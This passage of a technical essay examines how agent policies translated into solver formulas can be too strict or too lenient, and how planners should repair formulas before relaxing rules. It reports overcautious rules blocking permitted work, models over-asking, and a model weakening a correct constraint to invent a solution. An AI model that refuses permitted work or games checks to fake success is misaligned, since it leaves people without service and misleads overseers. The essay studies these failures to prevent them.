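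A refusal in a replay doesn't show that the task is infeasible either. The recorded conversation continues unchanged, but a live agent could ask for the missing confirmation and try again. The rules refused five of the six booking calls in successful airline conversations, yet enforcing them on a live agent raised its success rate across all airline tasks from 39.2% to 47.6%.

### An airline policy tested both ways

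In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had Qwen3-235B translate the same benchmark's airline policy into 16 rules for refusing calls. They tested the rules on 33 written cases with expected verdicts. The rules gave the right verdict in 32 cases and were too lenient in the other, because no rule stopped customers from paying for a flight change with a travel certificate. They also replayed the 49 data-changing actions in the benchmark's reference solutions, and the rules blocked none of them.

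A replay like this has to preserve the order of the actions. One reference solution upgrades a basic economy reservation and then changes its flights. When a live agent tried to change the flights first, the rules blocked the change, as the policy requires.

The rules had been corrected once against reference solutions. One rule had treated a swap between New York's JFK and LaGuardia airports as a change to the trip's endpoints, and another had blocked the cancellation of reservations with a flight already flown. On an older version of the tasks, correcting these two rules reduced wrongly blocked actions from four to one out of 55. The corrections made no difference to the 49 actions, because the rules had not blocked any of them before.

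A fresh translation of the same policy, made without those corrections, did much worse. It blocked 10 of the 49 reference actions and passed 28 of the 33 tests. In four of the five failures, the new rules blocked an action they should have allowed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the extra blocking to stricter rules about basic economy, which varied from one translation to the next. A good test result therefore applies only to the translation that produced it, so developers need to repeat the tests whenever a model translates the policy again.

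Rules that allow all 49 permitted actions may still wrongly block others. If the 49 were a random sample, rules that blocked 6% of all permitted actions would still allow all 49 about one time in twenty (0.94⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05).

### Cases generated by a solver

A solver can also generate cases when there are no recordings. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to build tests for agents from procedural manuals. For each scenario, GPT-5.4 writes a set of checks that a correct run should pass. Separately, it writes a model of the tools, listing what must be true before each call and what changes afterwards. The solver Z3 then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the tool model disagree.

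The first search looks for sequences that pass every check but break the tool model. Such a sequence suggests that the checks are too lenient or the tool model is too strict. A second search looks for over-strict checks, one at a time. If M is the tool model and c₁, …, cₙ are the checks, the search for check j asks whether this formula is satisfiable:

M ∧ ⋀ₖ≠ⱼ cₖ ∧ ¬cⱼ

If such a sequence exists, the solver returns one that only check j rejects. In the paper's example, an agent handles requests for office hardware and may assign a warehouse picker if the item is in stock. Suppose a check required the agent to search an old ordering portal first, although the manual requires this only for purchases. The solver could return the sequence "check the stock, assign a picker", and a reader would see that the manual allows it.

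However, this search also flags correct checks. If a check requires the agent to assign a picker, the solver can return a sequence in which the agent checks the stock and stops, which the tool model allows. The formula is satisfiable whenever a check rules out a sequence that the tool model and the other checks allow. A language model therefore has to judge which flagged checks to remove, and someone has to compare the solver's sequence with the manual before it can count as a known permitted action.

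Of 703 generated scenarios, 297 passed this validation. Anand and colleagues inspected all 297 and removed another 12, some because a check demanded an exact string in a tool's argument and would therefore fail a correct call worded differently. They found no case in which the checks and the tool model shared an invented requirement, even though the same language model had written both. They did not review the conflicts in the scenarios that failed, so their results don't show how often the checks were too strict.

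### What manual audits catch

In their clause-by-clause audit of Soteria's formulas, He and colleagues made sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This kind of coverage check finds missing formulas but not over-strict ones, because an over-strict formula still counts as covering its clause.

Completed tasks are better evidence than perfect compliance about whether rules are too strict. Each task an agent finishes under the rules shows that they allow at least one way to do it, while an agent can comply perfectly by never acting. With Soteria, agents finished 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than with the best rival method, depending on the model and benchmark.

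Winston and colleagues ran the benchmark to find formulas that were too lenient, then tightened them. With the finished rules, the agent made fewer wrong changes to the data but also fewer correct ones, and its overall success rate rose slightly. It may have made fewer correct changes because the formulas were too strict, because facts were misread, or because it gave up after a refusal. Comparing the refused calls with the benchmark's expected calls would help distinguish these explanations.

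Developers sometimes make a rule stricter on purpose. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 formal rules by hand and found two that were stricter than the written policy. Of the 1,702 calls their system stopped, 164 broke no rules other than those two. If a planner's stricter rules are labelled and one appears in a minimal conflicting set, a developer knows to test the written version first.

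### A medical policy that blocked every write

A high block rate is hard to interpret without evidence that compliant work is possible. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* translated an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, a language for access rules. It then replayed recorded runs from three versions of the agent. The first sent plain web requests, the second had a separate tool for each operation, and the third added hand-written safeguards for 23 of the rules. The table covers ordinary tasks, with no attempt to manipulate the agent. The last column is the paper's totals minus its counts for runs with a write, meaning an attempt to change a record.

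| Version of the agent | Runs with a write: blocked | Runs without a write: blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Separate tools | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Separate tools and safeguards | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |

The paper attributes the high rates to broader coverage: the hand-written safeguards enforced only 23 rules, so a fuller translation should catch more violations. But formal rules that were too strict would produce the same numbers. The last column also conflicts with the paper's statement that the system cannot block a run without a write. Many of the blocks in that column probably came from rules about looking up data, including one on the number of queries, which blocked 139 calls across all the experiments.

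The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation. Each fired 416 times. Both depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, but Cedar keeps no record of earlier events, and the paper leaves rules about an agent's history for future work. If the replay didn't supply a record of confirmations, the confirmation rule would have blocked every write, including any that a doctor had confirmed. The matching counts are equally consistent with this explanation and with agents that never restated the patient's identity or asked for confirmation.

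Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when they wrote a banking policy for another benchmark. Their first version required a separate confirmation from the user, but each task consisted of a single instruction, so the user could never confirm. They noticed the problem in runs without attacks and rewrote the clause.

None of the 89 blocked runs shows that an agent could have changed a record while obeying the rules. In the other two rows, six runs with a write were not blocked, but the paper doesn't report whether those agents finished their tasks or followed the written policy. Its automatic checks don't test whether the agent can meet every condition with the tools it has.

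Someone could test this by writing out a run of one blocked task in which the agent finds the patient, restates their identity, gets confirmation and submits a valid order. If Cedar allowed every call, the rules would leave at least one way to do the task, and the coverage explanation would become more plausible. If Cedar refused a call, the rule responsible would be the first to compare with the text.

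Sankar and colleagues show why block rates need this kind of check. In one experiment, their system cut the success rate of direct attacks on agents from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because they had let the agents read data but not change it.

### When records, text and intentions disagree

Past behaviour is an imperfect guide to what the rules allow. Of the 239 retail conversations that Yu and colleagues' unguarded agent completed successfully, 52 contained a policy violation, mostly because the agent made a second change on one confirmation. Reference solutions can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' rules blocked calls in four recorded conversations that had ended with the database in the expected state. All four came from the same task, whose reference solution cancelled a reservation that could not be cancelled under the policy. A later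 version of the benchmark fixed the solution by upgrading the reservation to business class first.

Correcting formulas to fit such records can make them depart from the written rules. Zhang and colleagues removed the ban on cancelling partly flown reservations because the reference solutions contradicted it. From the same airline policy, however, He and colleagues formalized a rule that allows cancellation only if no flight has been flown. If the airline wants to allow cancellation of partly flown reservations, it should change its policy; otherwise, the corrected rules are too lenient.

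Records also contain few rare cases. The successful conversations in Yu and colleagues' replay included no call to the tool that issues compensation certificates, so the replay could not test the confirmation rule for that tool. Many exceptions have the same problem because rule writers often add them for unusual situations. A year of requests for customer records might include no legal hold, for example. So someone should write at least one test for every "unless" and "except" in the policy, however much recorded data there is.

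A faithful formula can also fail a test because the text doesn't say what its authors meant. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define a policy gap as the set of situations and actions for which the written policy and the real requirements give different answers. They looked at airline and retail tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and found three kinds of gap:

- **Unclear scope.** The airline's policy says that travel insurance pays for cancellations for health or weather reasons. The expected solution also cancels insured flights when the customer's plans change.
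- **Missing exception.** The shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. The expected solution replaces a broken chair with an identical one.
- **False condition.** The airline offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking. The expected solution also compensates those who keep it.

Suppose a customer with a broken chair wants an identical replacement. A faithful translation of the exchange rule into a formula makes that task infeasible, so retranslating the rule will not help. If the shop would add an exception for broken goods when told of this case, this is a drafting conflict. A refused test case can therefore have four explanations, depending on the text of the rules and on what their authors want.

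| Text allows the action | Authors want to allow it | What needs correcting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The formula | Sending a copy to a customer who asked |
| No | Yes | The text, then the formula | Replacing a broken chair with an identical one |
| No | No | The test case | Cancelling a reservation that doesn't qualify |
| Yes | No | The text | Sending one customer fifty copies in a day, if the company forgot to set a limit |

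Choi and colleagues assume that the benchmark's expected solutions show what the company really wants. Other researchers have treated mismatches between those solutions and the written rules as mistakes in the benchmark, and changed the solutions to fit the text. Yu and colleagues, who follow the text, count exchanging an item for an identical one as a violation. Researchers can choose either view for a simulated shop, but a real shop's planner should ask whoever wrote the exchange rule.

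## Correcting the translation before relaxing a rule

When no plan satisfies every formal rule, a planner can correct a formula to match the written rule, or relax a rule that was translated correctly. Either change can make a plan possible, so the planner can't tell from the solver's next result whether it chose the right one.

### Two opposite mistakes

In the customer-records example, R1*, the ban without its exception, conflicts with R2, the duty to send a copy within thirty days. A planner that treats this conflict as genuine may suspend R2, so the customer never gets the copy that the company is required to send. Suspending R1* would let the agent send the copy, but it would also lift the correct part of the ban, so the agent could send records that nobody had asked for. In both cases the wrong formula stays in the policy, and the conflict recurs with the next customer.

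The opposite mistake can happen when a long legal hold brings R2 into conflict with R3, the ban on copying records under hold. A planner that suspects a mistranslation may rewrite R3 until it finds a plan, perhaps by adding "unless the customer asks". The agent will then copy records under hold for any customer who asks, and its formal policy will permit this.

| | Spurious conflict | Genuine conflict |
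|---|---|---|
| Planner edits a formula | Correct, if the new formula matches the text | The formula no longer matches the text |
| Planner relaxes a rule | The agent breaks a sound rule, and the wrong formula stays | Correct, if someone with authority chose which rule gives way |

A wrong edit to a translated formula is harder to notice than a wrong relaxation. A planner can log a relaxation as an exception for one task, but an edited formula applies to every later task and causes no further conflict.

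Checking the translation should come first because anyone who can read the policy can do it, whereas relaxing a rule requires the authority to decide which rule matters more. Relaxing a rule also removes the conflict that would have led someone to find the mistranslated formula.

### Relaxing without checking the translation

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flies drones from instructions in ordinary English. A small language model translates each instruction into a temporal logic formula with time limits and regions, and a solver looks for a flight path that satisfies it. If there is none, the system finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints and traces them back to parts of the formula. For each part, a language model chooses whether to loosen the time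 limit or the physical condition, and the solver works out how much loosening is needed. The model cannot relax safety conditions, such as avoiding obstacles and no-fly zones.

In the paper's example, a drone must avoid an obstacle and reach its goal within 20 seconds. The obstacle blocks the direct route, and the drone can't fly around it in time, so the system extends the deadline to 30 seconds. The formula matched the instruction, so the extension relaxed the rule, although the paper calls it a repair. The procedure starts automatically and has no step for the operator to approve the later arrival.

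The system does not test the translation before relaxing a rule. The model receives the original instruction beside the formula, so it might detect a mismatch, but it can only answer "loosen the time" or "loosen the condition". Ping and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that a misread instruction can make a task infeasible. Their translator's formula exactly matched the reference for 98.0% of about 4,000 test sentences, but they don't report how many of the roughly 80 mismatches would have made a flight impossible.

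Suppose an operator asks a drone to visit one of two sites within a minute, and the translator writes "and" instead of "or". If the drone can't reach both sites in time, the system might extend the deadline, even though the drone could have met the original deadline by visiting either site.

Safety rules should be exempt from relaxation, but their translations still need checking because they can be too strict. If the translator told the drone to avoid a region that the operator never excluded, the system could respond only by loosening correct parts of the mission.

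*Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) also keeps hard requirements strict. It gives each negotiable requirement φ an allowance δ_φ ≥ 0 and finds the smallest total allowance, Δ_min, that makes a plan possible. A positive Δ_min means that the formulas conflict, but either a correctly translated deadline or a misread one can cause the conflict.

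### Editing until a plan appears

*ORPilot* (2026), a tool that turns business problems into optimization programs, makes the opposite assumption. Whenever the solver finds no solution, a language model revises the program. The paper calls this counterproductive when the problem itself is impossible, for example because a company's factories can't meet its customers' demand. It proposes a classifier that would identify the cause first, so that the tool could report an impossible problem to the user and stop.

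Sarkar measured what happens when a model revises without knowing the cause. The 77 test problems covered graph colouring, packing, team assignment, seating, timetables, duty rosters and Latin squares. Fourteen had no solution. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V3.2, translated the problems for a solver and could revise each translation up to three times.

In one version of the test, the model received only the solver's raw message, such as "no answer set". In the other, it received the minimal conflicting set of constraints and an instruction to correct or remove a constraint if it misstated the problem, but to change nothing if the problem itself was infeasible. The table shows how often each model gave a "solution" to one of the 14 impossible problems.

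| Model | Answering without a solver | Revising after the bare message | Revising after seeing the conflicting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3 (21%) | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 11 (79%) | 1 (7%) |

DeepSeek invented no solutions when it answered directly, so the revision loop seems to have caused the invented solutions. One impossible problem was to colour four points, all connected to each other, with three colours so that no connected points matched. After the bare message, DeepSeek weakened its correct rule against matching colours and returned a colouring in which two connected points matched. When the feedback identified that rule as the conflict, DeepSeek kept it unchanged, and the system correctly reported that the problem had no solution.

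Gemma showed no such difference. It invented no solutions under either kind of feedback, and its overall accuracy was 89.6% with the conflicting set and 88.3% without it, a difference of one problem.

The conflicting set can also help a model find a real translation error. In the over-strict duty roster, for example, the model was given the seven conflicting constraints, corrected only the staffing requirement for the last day, and produced a valid roster after one revision.

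Gemma got none of the 12 rosters right without revision, and only four when it revised them using the conflicting sets. Knowing which constraints conflict helps little if the model can't write the counting rules correctly. Gemma did better when it reasoned step by step without the solver, getting 98.7% of all the problems right and inventing no solutions. Having the model work through the problem directly could therefore be a way to check a "no solution" result.

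Sarkar gives four caveats:

- Only one of the two models benefited from seeing the conflicting set.
- Every system received the decision variables and their allowed values, which made the task easier than ordinary translation.
- The solver route needed more model calls than direct prompting.
- A different prompt, or a worked example of counting, might have reduced the roster failures.

Another problem with the comparison is that only the message with the conflicting set included a sentence allowing the model to leave an infeasible problem unchanged. The paper attributes DeepSeek's improvement to the set, but adding that sentence to the bare message might have prevented many of the invented solutions too. Any planner that requests revisions from a model could easily include it as a precaution.

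### Reviews that break correct formulas

Asking a model to look for mistakes in its own translation can make the translation worse, even when no conflict is involved. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had four models translate problems from five benchmarks into logic, constraint programs or planning descriptions. Each model then reviewed and rewrote its own work. This broke 1,006 of the 8,559 initially correct translations (11.8%), more than it fixed. On the logic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of their wrong translations, but also 90.6% of their correct ones.

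The paper's alternative, DRAGO, looks for faults with ordinary code that checks names and data types, runs extra solver tests, and compares some details with the problem text. A model rewrites the translation only if a check finds a serious fault, and the code keeps the new version only if it has fewer such faults. DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 correct translations (1.3%), and its average accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than that of self-review.

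DRAGO's checks also wrongly flagged 42.6% of the correct logic translations, so the test for accepting rewrites mattered a lot. On one logic benchmark, Haiku scored 89.4% with that test. Without it, Haiku scored 77.0%, about the same as with no revision.

In a bus-scheduling problem, a generated program required shifts to cover work items 1 to 24, but the data numbered them from 0 to 23. The model's self-review attributed the failure to the number 0 in the data, and its revised program still had no solution. DRAGO removed groups of constraints in turn, found that the coverage requirement caused the conflict, and reported the range of numbers in the data. The model then limited the requirement to items that a shift could cover.

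The constraint that DRAGO finds this way is sometimes correct. In the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, it flagged the correct rule that the boat must alternate between banks. The mistake was that the program required eight crossings instead of seven, and an even number brings the boat back to its starting point. Deleting the rule would have given a plan for a different puzzle.

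A planner for norms couldn't use DRAGO unchanged. When a constraint program has no solution, DRAGO treats that as a fault and rejects any rewrite that still has none. Given R2 and R3 during a long hold, it could accept only a rewrite that made the two compatible, and no faithful translation can do that. DRAGO has a better safeguard for planning problems, where it rejects any rewrite that reduces the number of goals. A planner for norms could similarly reject any edit that weakens a rule without support from the text.

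In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) provide further evidence that a feasible result can be wrong. They inserted errors into supply-chain models and let language models fix them, including by relaxing or dropping constraints. About one in four fixes that restored feasibility broke basic principles of supply-chain planning. For instance, relaxing a capacity limit can produce a plan in which one stage of the chain orders ten times what it can physically handle.

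### An order of work

AWS tells users of its Automated Reasoning checks to "always check the translation first" when a test fails. "Translation" here means only the step that turns the tested question and answer into variables, which can record "2 years" of service as 2 months instead of 24. AWS treats rules extracted wrongly from the source document as a separate cause of failure, to consider once the variables are right. If the service returns IMPOSSIBLE, users should likewise look for contradictory statements in the input before they look for conflicting rules.

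A planner can follow a similar order:

1. Check the starting facts, the list of actions and the number of steps searched. Then solve the task without any norms. If it is still infeasible, the norms are not the cause.
2. Find the minimal conflicting sets.
3. Compare each rule in those sets with the written text, and test it on actions known to be permitted.
4. Repair the formulas that the text shows to be wrong, and record the words that justify each change.
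5. Solve again. If a conflict remains that contains an unchecked rule, return to step 2.
6. Once every rule in the remaining conflicts matches the text, stop editing and refer those conflicts to the people responsible for the policy.

The wolf and goat puzzle shows why step 1 includes the number of steps. Step 5 can uncover a conflict that an earlier error had hidden, but if the checker settles each translation only once, the loop ends after at most as many rounds of checking as there are rules.

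Step 4 can borrow a method from *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) for limiting edits to optimization programs. Before a model changes anything, ordinary code lists the parts it may edit, the parts it may only read, the content it must preserve, and the conditions for accepting the result. If this method were applied to R1*, the model could edit that formula but not R2 or R3. If the fault were a shared variable, such as `message` for both legal notices and marketing, the list of editable parts would have to include every formula that needed to change with it.

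AWS has started to automate some of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (AWS, 2026) describes two workflows released in June. One finds changes that would make a policy pass the customer's tests, and the other rewrites variable and type descriptions to make them less ambiguous.

The first workflow depends on the quality of the tests. Suppose a test requires the company to send a copy during a legal hold because R2's deadline is near. The policy can pass only if the workflow weakens R3, which would remove a genuine conflict. Tests should therefore cover only cases that the rule writers have already settled.

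An example in AWS's documentation shows a change that is better supported because the source document justifies it. A chat assistant finds that a rule requires 24 months of service where the source document requires 12, and it proposes a correction. The user approves the correction before the assistant submits it.

Who receives the referral in step 6 depends on the problem. The rule writers can settle a disputed reading or amend the policy for a case they overlooked, but if they meant both rules, someone with the authority to rank the rules has to do so. A useful referral quotes the written rules and describes one concrete case, since the person deciding may not be able to read the formulas.

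### Both conflicts in the customer-records example

Suppose the formal policy contains R1*, R2 and R3, and two customers ask for copies on day 0. The first customer's record is not under legal hold, but the second customer's is, from day 0 to day 30.

| Step | First customer | Second customer |
|---|---|---|
| Check facts and actions | No hold, and the sending tool works | The legal department confirms the hold's dates |
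| Find minimal conflicting sets | {R1*, R2} | {R1*, R2} and {R2, R3} |
| Compare rules with the text | R1* lacks "unless the customer asks" | R1* has the same error, and R2 and R3 match |
| Repair | Replace R1* with R1 | Replace R1* with R1 |
| Solve again | Send the copy on day 3 | {R2, R3} still conflicts |
| Refer | Nothing to refer | Ask the company about R2 and R3 |

A planner that relaxed rules first could have removed both of the second customer's conflicts by suspending R2, but nobody would have found the error in R1*. After R1* is corrected, the company faces the choice that its written rules actually create.

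The first step could also have settled the second case. If the legal department had replied that the hold ended before R2's deadline, repairing R1* would have been enough.

If the company meant both R2 and R3, the legal department might decide that R3 prevails and that the customer gets the copy when the hold ends. The planner would then postpone R2's deadline for this record only. R2 would still apply to every other customer, and R3 would not change.

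### What the agent does meanwhile

While people check the rules, the agent can still do anything that is acceptable whatever they find. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to tasks with missing information. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every remaining possibility. It should ask a question if each possibility allows some action but no single action suits them all. It should propose relaxing a constraint only if the request is infeasible.

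For the first customer, the agent can log the request, tell the customer that the company is handling it, and prepare the copy, since neither R1* nor R1 forbids any of this. It should wait to send the copy, because it can't take back a record after sending it, and R2 allows thirty days. It also shouldn't tell the customer that company policy forbids sending a copy, because only the disputed formula forbids it. For the second customer, the agent shouldn't even prepare a copy, because R3 forbids copying.

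Current models may stop to ask more often than they need to. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 4,320 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. It correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 infeasible tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came in tasks where it already had enough information to act. The tasks supplied the constraints and offered no option to question their translation, so its perfect score on the infeasible tasks doesn't show that the model would have suspected R1*.

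Waiting can also do harm, because R2 has a deadline. If nobody has checked R1* by day 30, the company will have failed the first customer through delay alone. Each referral therefore needs its own earlier deadline, perhaps day 20, after which it goes to someone more senior.

For the second customer, waiting beyond day 30 has the same effect as ranking R3 above R2. Waiting is probably the better default, because the company can still send a copy late but can't take back a forbidden one. It still puts one of the company's rules above another, so the company should approve it before the agent relies on it.
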